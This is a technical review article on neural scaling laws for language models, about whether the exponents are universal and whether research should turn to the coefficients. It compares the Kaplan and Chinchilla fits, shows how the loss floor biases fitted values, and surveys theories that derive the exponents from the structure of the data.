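# Neural scaling laws: are the exponents fixed, and should research turn to the coefficients?

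## What the exponent and the coefficient of a scaling law each tell us

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. The most studied scaling laws relate a large language model's prediction error to the number of its parameters, the amount of text it trains on and the amount of computation used in training. The error falls as a power of each quantity, so it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) followed some of these lines over a more than millionfold increase in the resource. Developers use such laws to estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it, and to decide how big it should be.

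A power law has two numbers, an exponent and a coefficient. In *Neural Scaling Universality* (June 2026), Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, so research should turn to the coefficients. Judging that advice requires knowing what each number does and how much changing either would help.

### Loss, and the part of it that scale can remove

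A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss L, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 2.3 nats means the model gave the right token a probability of about one in ten, as a geometric average.

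No model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. After "the coin came up", the best possible predictor gives heads and tails equal probability, and its loss is 0.69 nats. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the general, exact identity that the loss equals the conditional entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's. The entropy depends only on the text. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it would be zero for a perfect model.

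Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, applied this split to scaling laws. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a power law. They called the constant the irreducible loss (L0 here) and identified it with the entropy, and they called the power law the reducible loss and identified it with the divergence. This assumes that a transformer (the network design that nearly all language models share) would model the data exactly if its size and its training data grew without limit. If that is false, the fitted L0 also includes the loss from whatever a transformer can never learn.

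For language, Henighan and colleagues could not extract a meaningful L0 even from the largest models of 2020. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) did include one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and wrote that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. Later fits to web text have mostly put L0 between about 1.7 and 2.0 nats per token, according to the values that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) collected in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. These values are all extrapolations, since nobody has observed L0 directly, and they would change if the text were split into tokens differently.

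### Slope and height

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For each token, Kaplan and colleagues count about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. That makes C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. If C is fixed, a bigger model must therefore train on less text, and the compute-optimal split between model size and text is the one that gives the lowest loss.

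Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as L0 plus one power law in N and another in D. Minimise that sum at fixed C and the two terms shrink in step, so the best attainable loss is again a single power law in compute. If the separate exponents are a and b, the combined one is ab/(a + b); two exponents of 1/3 combine into 1/6. Along the compute-optimal path, then:

L = L0 + c/C^α

Here α is the exponent and c the coefficient. Subtracting L0 and taking logarithms gives

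log(L − L0) = log c − α · log C

which is a straight line when log(L − L0) is plotted against log C. The exponent is the steepness of its descent. The coefficient sets its height. Changing c slides the whole line up or down without tilting it, and changing α tilts it. The line is straight only if L0 is right: subtract too little and the points flatten out at large C, subtract too much and they plunge. The choice of L0 therefore affects the α that a fit returns, which is one reason published exponents disagree.

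Liu and Gore set α = 1/6, fitted the compute-optimal points from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and got L0 = 1.76 and c = 1,710, with C in single operations. The reducible loss is then 0.79 nats at 10^20 operations and 0.54 at 10^21. The tenfold increase in compute removes 32% of the reducible loss, because 10^(−1/6) is 0.68. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute, wherever one starts. The coefficient does not affect these ratios. If c were twice as large, every reducible loss would double, but the tenfold increase would still remove 32%.

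| Exponent α | Reducible loss removed by doubling compute | Reducible loss removed by tenfold compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3% | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 1/10 | 7% | 21% | 1,024 times |
| 1/6 | 11% | 32% | 64 times |
| 1/5 | 13% | 37% | 32 times |

Published compute exponents for transformer language models mostly fall between the values in the first and third rows of this table, so getting α right matters a lot.

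Scaling may still bring important gains when the total loss falls only slightly, as in the worked example, where it fell by 10%, from 2.55 to 2.30 nats. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and retrained them to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even after the total generative loss had begun to level off near its floor.

### What an improved method is worth

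Suppose a laboratory has an old training method with numbers c and α and a new one with c′ and α′. Both face the same text, so L0 is the same. Gundlach and colleagues measure the improvement by a compute-equivalent gain, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) reaches the loss that the old method reaches with C. A gain of 2 means that half the compute will do. Setting the two reducible losses equal gives

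c/C^α = c′/(C/f)^α′

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (c/c′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the second factor drops out. The gain is then (c/c′)^(1/α) at every scale, and the two lines are parallel on the log-log plot. When α is small, even a modest reduction in the coefficient saves a lot of compute, because extra compute lowers the loss so slowly. With α = 1/6, a new method that lowers c by 10% has a gain of (1/0.9)^6, or about 1.9, so it nearly halves the compute needed to reach a given loss.

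When the exponents differ, the gain depends on C. If two methods tie at 10^21 operations, and the old one has α = 1/6 and the new one α′ = 1/5, the formula reduces to f = (C/10^21)^(1/6). The new method's gain is 3.2 at 10^24 operations and 10 at 10^27. At 10^18, f is 0.32, so the new method needs about three times as much compute as the old one, and a researcher who tested it only on small models would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point: methods whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in small experiments, and finding them may take a lot of compute.

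A plot of the gain against compute is flat if a new method has improved the coefficient and rises if it has improved the exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) read their experiments this way in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. Making their standard transformer deeper and narrower gave a gain of about 1.08 at all sizes. A design that includes adding layers partway through training gave a gain of 1.30 at 10^18 operations and 1.55 at 10^20. Over a range that short, it takes careful tuning to tell a gentle rise from a flat line, and Chen and colleagues show that reusing one design's settings for another can hide a difference in exponent.

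Much work on AI progress assumes that algorithmic progress leaves the slope of the scaling curve unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. It attributes all algorithmic progress to shifts of that line and leaves possible changes in slope to future work.

### The units of a coefficient

The exponent is a pure number, but the coefficient c depends on the unit of compute. Because c/C^α is in nats, c has units of nats times operations to the power α. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a compute exponent of 0.050 (with no L0 in the formula). The coefficient of that same curve is about 2.7 if one counts compute in petaflop-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10^19 operations, and about 26 if one counts single operations. They warned that the constants in their laws also depend on the vocabulary and how text is split into tokens,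 and so have no fundamental meaning.

When two methods share an exponent, changing the unit multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, so the ratio c/c′ and the gain that depends on it stay the same. When the exponents differ, the factors differ too, and the ranking of the coefficients can flip. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, trained small transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before transformers, and fitted both with L0 = 1.9. The LSTM's coefficient looks twice as good as the transformer's (39.7 against 86.2, where lower is better), but the LSTM is worse at every size in the experiment because its exponent is 0.067 and the transformer's is 0.093.

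The LSTM has the lower coefficient because the coefficient is the reducible loss at C = 1, a training run of a single operation. The two fitted lines cross near 10^13 operations, about a thousandth of the compute of the smallest run in the fit, and the LSTM has the lower loss only below that point. If compute is counted in units of 10^16 operations, where the fitted range begins, the coefficients become 3.4 for the LSTM and 2.8 for the transformer. With the published values, the formula for f(C) gives the transformer a gain of about 7 at 10^16 operations and, by extrapolation, about 50 at 10^19.

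Extrapolations have the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they checked how much this estimate changes if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger. With the coefficients held fixed, the estimate ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. When they instead held the loss fixed at 10^16 operations, a point they had measured, it ranged from 485 to 35,860. The second range is still wide, but most of the first came from holding the coefficients fixed, which pivots the line about a hypothetical run of one operation.

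There are two ways to make coefficients comparable. Chen and colleagues divide C by a reference compute C0 before raising it to a power, which turns the coefficient into the reducible loss at C0, in nats. These coefficients can be compared across exponents, but the comparison holds at C0 and may reverse at other amounts of compute. Liu and Gore instead impose the same exponents on every model family, so that all the coefficients share units. This is valid if the exponents are the same. If they are not, each fitted coefficient absorbs the error in its exponent, and a difference between two coefficients may actually be a difference in slope. The case for studying coefficients therefore depends on the case for fixed exponents more than it might seem.

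### Universality

The idea that exponents might be fixed while coefficients vary comes from statistical physics. Near the critical point of a fluid, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities vanishes as a power of the distance from the critical temperature. The magnetisation of a heated magnet vanishes in a similar way. Experiments tabulated in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* show that the measured exponents substantially agree across simple fluids, mixtures of two liquids and magnets with a single preferred axis. Physicists say that such systems belong to one universality class. As Moueddene, Donoso and Berche (2024) explain in *Ralph Kenna's scaling relations in critical phenomena*, the exponents depend only on very general properties such as the number of spatial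 dimensions. The amplitudes, as physicists call the coefficients, depend on microscopic detail and differ even between a square and a triangular lattice. Certain combinations of amplitudes, such as the ratio of the specific-heat amplitudes just above and just below the critical temperature, are still universal because the material-specific factors cancel.

Liu and Gore hypothesize that current language models form a class in this sense: new data or a new architecture changes c but not α. Since L0 is a property of the text, c would then be the only one of the three numbers that a better design can improve, and a theory of what determines c would be more valuable than another theory of α. The first question, though, is whether α is fixed, and that depends partly on whether the exponents researchers have fitted since 2017 agree closely enough to count as one number.

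## 2017 to 2024: measuring the exponents, and why fits disagree

The claim that a better model changes the coefficient but not the exponent dates from the first large measurement of scaling in deep learning, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The team, at Baidu Research, used roughly 50 years of GPU time. They cut training sets into slices, each about twice the size of the last, and searched at each slice for the model size that gave the lowest validation error. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four areas they tested: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

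Hestness and colleagues trained next-word prediction models on 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus and found that the loss fell as D^−0.066, where D is the amount of training data. Recurrent networks with two layers, four layers or a quite different internal design all had almost exactly this exponent. For models that predict the next character, the exponent was 0.094 with one optimizer and 0.095 with another, though the better optimizer lowered the whole curve by about 5%. The exponent was 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.35 for image classification. Hestness and colleagues concluded that the problem domain sets the exponent and that architecture only shifts the curve. If exponents are shared, they argued, researchers can compare architectures on small datasets and trust the ranking at scale.

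All their language models were recurrent, so the designs they compared were fairly similar. They also fitted the language results with a power law that had no constant term, and their translation experiment shows how much that can matter. For models of a fixed size, they added a constant for the error that remains once a model reaches its capacity, and got exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. For the best model at each data size, they used no constant and got 0.13.

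### Kaplan: three power laws and no floor

Kaplan and colleagues moved the measurement to transformers and to a far wider range of model sizes. They trained on WebText2, a collection of about 23 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and isolated one resource at a time:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop-days

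For the parameter law, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For the data law, it trained one large model on subsets of 22 million tokens upwards, stopping when the test loss no longer improved. For the compute law, it picked the best model at each compute budget and corrected for the inefficiency of its large batches (a batch is the set of tokens processed between parameter updates). Without that correction, the compute exponent was 0.057.

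None of the three formulas includes a floor, L0. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must eventually level off, but they saw no sign of this in their data. They also noticed that their laws contradicted one another at larger scales. They estimated that compute-efficient training needs so little extra data that, under the data law, the loss could fall only as about C^−0.03, whereas under the compute law it would fall as C^−0.05. The two lines cross near 10^4 petaflop-days, at a loss of about 1.7 nats, which Kaplan and colleagues conjectured might be the entropy of text. Later studies that fitted a floor directly found similar values.

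### Chinchilla, and a repair to its arithmetic

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 transformers of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. They gave every run a learning-rate schedule that matched its length. (The learning rate is the size of each parameter update.) Their fitted law is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

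The N term is the loss from a model too small to represent the best predictor, and the D term is the loss from training for a finite number of steps. Theory for simpler cases suggested an exponent of 1/2 for each. Both measured exponents were lower, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged future work to raise them, nearly the opposite of Liu and Gore's advice.

The law also changed how developers split their compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher and outperformed it.

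The numbers in the law itself were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original losses, so they recovered 240 of them from the colours of the points in a published scatter plot, to an accuracy of about 0.01. Their refit of the same formula is

L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The refitted data exponent is nearly 0.37, compared with 0.28 in the original. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that they had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, which made their optimizer stop before it reached the best fit. The early stop also explains the original's narrow confidence interval, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate would require about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by 13% at 10^11 tokens.

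The refit fits the points better, and its agreement with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods also strongly supports it. At Chinchilla's scale, the refit and those two methods all give about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original formula implies about 70.

### Why Kaplan's compute exponent was a third of Chinchilla's

Combining the N and D exponents as the previous section described gives a compute exponent of 0.155 for the original Chinchilla law and 0.178 for the refit, compared with Kaplan's 0.050. All three laws describe transformers predicting web text, so a real difference in the exponent would be surprising.

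Most of the gap comes from fitting the loss without its floor, L0. If L = L0 + c/C^α, the slope of the total loss on a log-log plot is α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, (L − L0)/L. In the previous section's example, where α = 1/6, the reducible share at 10^20 operations is 31%, so the apparent exponent is 0.167 × 0.31 = 0.052. Fitting a power law without a floor near that point will therefore give an exponent very close to Kaplan's.

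Parameter counting also contributed, because Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the vectors a language model keeps for each token in its vocabulary. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, estimated from Chinchilla's model configurations that a model with N other parameters has about 47,500 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. The embeddings outnumber the other parameters nearly five to one at a million parameters, match them at ten million, and add less than 5% at a billion. Leaving them out underestimates the compute used by small runs, which stretches the compute axis at its lower end and flattens the line.

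Pearce and Song then tested whether these causes were enough to explain the disagreement. They used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial losses at Kaplan's model sizes, counted parameters in Kaplan's way and fitted a power law without a floor. The resulting compute exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, compared with the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before their batch correction. The optimal model size grew as C^0.74 to C^0.78, compared with C^0.73 in Kaplan and C^0.50 in Chinchilla.

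Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reached a similar answer by experiment and found causes that the simulation could not reveal. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters in more than 900 runs, starting with Kaplan's set-up and correcting it one piece at a time. With the original set-up, the optimal model size on RefinedWeb, a web-text dataset, grew as C^0.84. Counting the compute of the output layer, which turns the model's final vector into a score for each token, lowered the exponent to 0.71.

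The next cause was warmup, the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so at low compute budgets the best runs finished before warmup did. Making warmup proportional to model size lowered the exponent to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate decay schedule, but correcting that lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the learning rate, the batch size and one other optimizer setting for each model size gave 0.50, without any decay.

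These studies explain the conflict over how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, but the best split doesn't determine the exponents. With exponents a and b for parameters and data, the optimal model size grows with compute C as C^(b/(a+b)). This is C^0.5 whenever a equals b, whether both are 0.2 or both are 0.5. The returns from compute depend on ab/(a+b), and the studies still disagree about this value. With a loss floor in the formula, Porian and colleagues found a compute exponent of about 0.1, double Kaplan's but well short of Chinchilla's 0.155 to 0.178. Halving the reducible loss takes about 20 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.1 as with 0.178.

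Part of the reason may be scale. Porian et al.'s fits used at most about 2.6 × 10^19 operations, and even a run three times larger ended at a loss of 2.94 nats, far above any plausible floor. But Porian et al. also trained these models with a constant learning rate, and noticed that decay helped more as compute grew and seemed to make the loss fall faster. If so, the learning-rate schedule can change the measured exponent as well as the coefficient.

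### How the floor, the coefficient and the exponent trade off

A fit can be wrong and still look right, as a small calculation shows. The example law, L = 1.76 + 1,710/C^(1/6), gives losses of 2.93, 2.55 and 2.30 nats at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations. Someone who knew only these losses could assume a value for L0, subtract it from each, and fit a straight line through the logarithms of the remainders. The table gives the coefficient as the reducible loss at 10^20 operations.

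| L0 held at | Fitted α | Coefficient (nats at 10^20) | Largest miss on the three points | Predicted loss at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 2.58 | 0.027 | 1.26 |
| 1.60 | 0.138 | 0.96 | 0.007 | 1.74 |
| 1.76 (true) | 0.167 | 0.79 | 0 | 1.84 |
| 1.90 | 0.204 | 0.65 | 0.009 | 1.94 |

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about 0.02 nats between random seeds. Noise of that size makes the last three rows indistinguishable, though their exponents run from 0.14 to 0.20. A fit with a higher floor has less reducible loss, so its coefficient must be smaller. Its exponent must also be larger, because the reducible loss has to shrink by a larger fraction with each increase in compute. By 10^26 operations the three forecasts are 0.2 nats apart, which is more than the total reducible loss under the true law.

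The same thing happened with the Chinchilla data. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs, which had far less data per parameter than the others and unusually high losses, and repeated the fit with them included. The parameter exponent hardly moved between the fits, while the floor and the data term shifted together:

| Fit | L0 | Data exponent | Data coefficient | L0 + data term at 10^11 tokens | L0 + data term at 10^13 tokens | Implied compute exponent |
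|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.285 | 411 | 1.99 | 1.77 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.366 | 2,085 | 2.01 | 1.85 | 0.178 |
| The same, five runs added | 1.89 | 0.452 | 12,530 | 2.02 | 1.91 | 0.196 |

The data coefficient grows thirtyfold from top to bottom, but at 10^11 tokens, well inside the measured range, the three fits agree to within 0.03 nats. The coefficient's standard error is 1,293 in the refit, but with the five runs added it is 61,650, about five times the estimate. Kaplan's data law shifted in a similar way, but less, when Kaplan and colleagues fitted N and D jointly instead of separately. The data exponent rose from 0.095 to 0.103, and the constant inside the bracket fell to a third of its value.

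When the exponents are left free, ordinary training runs determine the coefficients very poorly, which matters for research on coefficients. The exponents are better determined. The refit gives 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. These estimates are consistent with 1/3 for both exponents, but also with many other values.

### What papers leave out, and the shape of the formula

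Readers can rarely check how much of a published exponent comes from choices like these. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 share the scores or the trained models. Of the papers that report how many data points they used, most fitted each law to fewer than 50, and some to four. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and the survey found no consensus on how far beyond the data a fitted law can be trusted.

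The formula itself is one of the choices. The Chinchilla law adds its terms, so doubling the data removes the same number of nats from a small model as from a large one. Kaplan's joint law does not have this property, because it places both resources inside one bracket:

L = [(N_c/N)^0.74 + D_c/D]^0.103

Here N_c and D_c are fitted constants. The choice of form affects the fitted exponents, because leaving out a real interaction between N and D distorts the other fitted values. *Skaling* (2026) compares the additive form with one that couples N and D, using a set of training runs called Farseer. Coupling reduced the error when extrapolating in model size to about a third of the additive form's, but for the most distant extrapolations the error fell by only 6%.

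### What collapsing curves have in common

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) adds evidence for universality by comparing the whole course of training across model sizes, where earlier work had mostly compared final losses. If each compute-optimal run is rescaled so that its compute and loss both equal 1 at the end, the curves for small and large models overlap. With learning-rate decay, the curves differ less between model sizes than between random seeds. This overlap appears for several datasets, architectures and schedules, but it fails when the training settings are scaled badly.

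It is tempting to read this as proof of a common exponent, but the Chinchilla formula predicts a collapse for any pair of exponents. At the compute-optimal point the N term and the D term are always in the ratio b to a. A fraction x of the way through the run, the N term is the same and the D term is larger by a factor of x^(−b). Dividing the reducible loss at that moment by its final value gives

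(b + a·x^(−b)) / (a + b)

in which neither the compute budget nor either coefficient appears. (This treats a half-finished run like a finished run on half the data, which ignores learning-rate decay.) Models of every size therefore share one curve, and the exponents decide which curve it is. Halfway through training the formula gives 1.12 with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents and 1.14 with the refitted ones. Two model families with noticeably different exponents could each collapse neatly onto curves that are hard to tell apart.

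Collapse is more useful as a test of the experiment. A badly tuned family of models gives a misleading slope, as Porian and colleagues found with warmup, and a failure to collapse would reveal the bad tuning before anyone fits an exponent.

### Laws whose slope changes

All the laws so far assume that one exponent holds across the whole range. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, drop this assumption. They build on a 2023 formula by Caballero and others, the broken neural scaling law, in which the log-log plot consists of straight stretches joined by smooth bends. For a single resource x and a single bend, the reducible loss has the form

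k · x^(−s) · (1 + (x^t/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

When x^t is much smaller than d, the bracket is close to 1 and the loss falls with exponent s. When x^t is much larger than d, the exponent is s + t. d sets where the bend lies, and f sets how gradual it is. The unified law extends this to several inputs at once, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. It can also describe losses that rise as an input grows. Caballero and colleagues report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than other formulas, including the Chinchilla form.

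If they are right, the exponent is only a local slope, and a value measured on smaller runs may not hold at the larger scales where it is needed. Older data give this some support. Hoffmann and colleagues got different slopes when they fitted lines separately to the first, middle and last thirds of their compute-optimal points.

However, a flexible curve will fit a bend whatever caused it. With one bend and a floor, the formula has six free parameters, compared with three for a simple power law with a floor, and the table above shows that the data only loosely constrain even three. Some bends also disappear with better training. Porian and colleagues found that a single power law with a floor extrapolated well for their fully tuned models and poorly for the others, and they suggest using a predictable trend as a sign of good tuning. The flexible law's better extrapolation is therefore good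 evidence that it describes the runs people actually do, including the badly tuned ones, but weaker evidence that the exponent of a well-tuned family changes with scale.

Liu and Gore avoid the trade-off by taking their exponents from theory and fitting only the other numbers. Whether that is sound depends on the theory. In the earliest explanations, the exponents came from the data, which would mean they are not universal.

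## 2020 to 2026: theories in which the data set the exponent

Most explanations of scaling laws since 2020 start from the structure of the data. Text and images contain some patterns that matter constantly and a long tail that matter less and less often. A larger model, or one with more training data, learns further into the tail. If the importance of the patterns falls as a power law, the loss from the unlearned patterns does too. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call this a leading hypothesis.

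The theories disagree about what the patterns are, so they give different formulas. As before, a is the exponent for parameters and b is the exponent for training data. The letter s is a power that describes the data alone.

### Approximating a function on a data manifold

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from the fact that networks can handle inputs with thousands of dimensions, such as the pixels of an image. They proposed that a trained network maps each input to a point on a surface of much lower dimension d, the data manifold, whose coordinates are the features that matter for the task. The network then approximates a smooth function on that surface by cutting the surface into cells and fitting each cell separately.

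If the cells have side length r, covering a d-dimensional surface takes about r^(−d) of them, so a model with N parameters can afford cells of side N^(−1/d). Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, compute piecewise linear functions. A linear piece misses a smooth function by an amount proportional to r². Squared-error loss is the square of the miss, or r⁴, and cross-entropy behaves the same way because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is quadratic for small errors. Substituting for r gives

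L − L0 ∝ N^(−4/d)

so a is 4/d. The d comes from the data and the 4 from the network, since a network that fitted a constant to each cell would get 2/d. The formula also explains why power laws last so long. With d = 12, halving the width of the cells takes 4,096 times the parameters and cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16, so a modest change in resolution stretches over several orders of magnitude in size.

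The coefficient depends on how sharply the function varies. When a model approximates the function with constant pieces, Sharma and Kaplan's bound on the loss is proportional to the square of the function's steepest slope, so a function that changes twice as fast can have four times the loss at every model size.

To test the formula, they measured d separately by recording a network's final-layer activations for many inputs and comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first for a fraction x^(−d) of points, so these distances give an estimate of d. When one network learned to imitate another whose number of inputs they controlled, the measured d closely matched 4/a.

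The theory fit language less well. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies d ≈ 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in GPT-type models. They expected some mismatch, because a function with special structure is easier to learn than a generic one, and the theory strictly implies only that a is at least about 4/d. But the 0.076 came from a fit without a loss floor. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies d ≈ 11, about an eighth of the measured value. For language, the theory gives a lower limit on the exponent of about 0.04, which real models easily exceed.

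In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, architecture can change the exponent only by finding a manifold of lower dimension. They thought this effect was small because the losses of LSTMs and transformers had differed by a constant factor in Kaplan's earlier work. In a later experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, the two architectures had different exponents, which suggests that the effect can be larger.

### Two regimes, one of them indifferent to the data

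Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the manifold theory to training data. With D training examples on a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). They called this regime resolution-limited. They proved that, under smoothness assumptions, the loss is at most a constant times D^(−1/d), and argued that typical losses fall faster, as D^(−4/d) or better for a good piecewise linear model. The constant in the bound depends on how steep the loss function is and on the steepness of the true function or the learned one, whichever is steeper. An architecture that learns smoother functions could therefore have a lower coefficient with the same exponent.

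The same team found a second, variance-limited regime, in which the exponent does not depend on d. When a model of fixed size has so much data that more would barely change it, training on a different sample of the same size would still give a slightly different model. These random differences add to the loss. Their variance falls as 1/D, like the variance of any average, so the extra loss does too. A similar argument for very wide networks gives an extra loss proportional to 1/width. The exponent is therefore 1 for any dataset, and only the coefficient, which depends on the size of these differences, varies. Bahri and colleagues observed exponents close to 1 across several architectures and image datasets.

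So a theory from the data-based tradition already contained universal exponents in 2021, but they don't match those measured for language. Chinchilla had many more training tokens than parameters, which ought to favour the variance-limited regime for data, yet its fitted data exponent is far below 1. One likely reason is that the argument is clearest for a model trained to convergence on a fixed dataset, while a language model is usually trained on each token only once.

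In the resolution-limited regime, Bahri and colleagues found that merging an image dataset's categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while switching to different images or adding noise to them changed it a lot. The exponent therefore seems to depend much more on the inputs than on the labels. Synthetic tasks followed the 4/d rule, where d is the dimension of the data, but real image datasets followed it only loosely.

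### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced the smooth surface with a list of separate skills, which they called quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th skill is needed on a fraction k^(−(1+s))/ζ(1+s) of predictions, where the zeta function ζ makes the fractions sum to 1. If lacking a needed skill costs Δ nats, a model with the first n skills has loss

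L ≈ L0 + Δ/(s·ζ(1+s)) · n^(−s)

The exponents a and b follow from n, the number of skills a model learns. If each skill takes q parameters, then n = N/q, so a = s. If each skill takes t training examples, the model learns the skills that appear at least t times in its data. Then n is proportional to (D/t)^(1/(1+s)), so b = s/(1+s).

This theory explains more about coefficients than the others do. A design that stores each skill in half as many parameters lowers the coefficient, which has the same effect on loss as doubling N, and a method that learns from half as many examples has the same effect as doubling D. Both gains are constant at every scale. The exponents do not change, because they depend on s, which describes how often text requires each skill.

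Michaud and colleagues first built a task on which the theory should hold, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed s = 0.4. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly, with slopes close to the predicted ones.

Their test on language was much looser. They took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, assuming that such predictions use the same skill. Group size fell with rank as a power of about −1.24, whereas the parameter exponent they had measured, 0.083, implied −1.083. They put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with any s from about 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan's and Chinchilla's parameter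 exponents, which differ by more than a factor of four.

The theory does badly on a sharper test, the relation between the exponents. It predicts b = a/(1 + a), so the data exponent b should always be smaller than a. The refitted Chinchilla law has a = 0.348, which predicts b = 0.258, but the fitted b is 0.366, with standard errors of only about 0.02. A different floor would shift b, but Besiroglu and colleagues' alternative fit moved it further from the prediction.

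Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. For most tokens, the loss improved gradually over many model sizes, which fits the theory only if predicting those tokens requires many skills at once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) relaxes the assumption with a model of data in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. The skill theory is one limit of this model. In another limit, the loss depends on how well the network can approximate a continuous distribution, much as in the manifold theory.

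### Power laws in the spectrum of the data

A third kind of pattern is a direction in which the data vary. A dataset's covariance matrix records how its input features vary together, and the matrix's eigenvalues measure the variance along each independent direction. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, plotted these eigenvalues for small colour images and for embedded Wikipedia text, and found that the i-th largest falls roughly as i^(−(1+s)) over a few orders of magnitude.

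In the simplest version of the argument, a linear model captures the n strongest directions and misses the variance in the rest. Adding up i^(−(1+s)) for every i beyond n gives about n^(−s)/s, so the loss falls with exponent s. The coefficient is the overall height of the spectrum divided by s. In the full model, which fits a linear output to randomly chosen nonlinear features, n is limited by the number of features or the number of training examples, whichever is smaller. So a and b both equal s, and the two resources should grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for Chinchilla.

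Maloney and colleagues summarise the result as "power-law in, power-law out" and list a lack of universality among their main findings. Purely random data have no power-law spectrum and give no scaling law. The power law also ends once the model or the training set outgrows the number of independent directions that generate the data. Nobody knows how large that number is for text.

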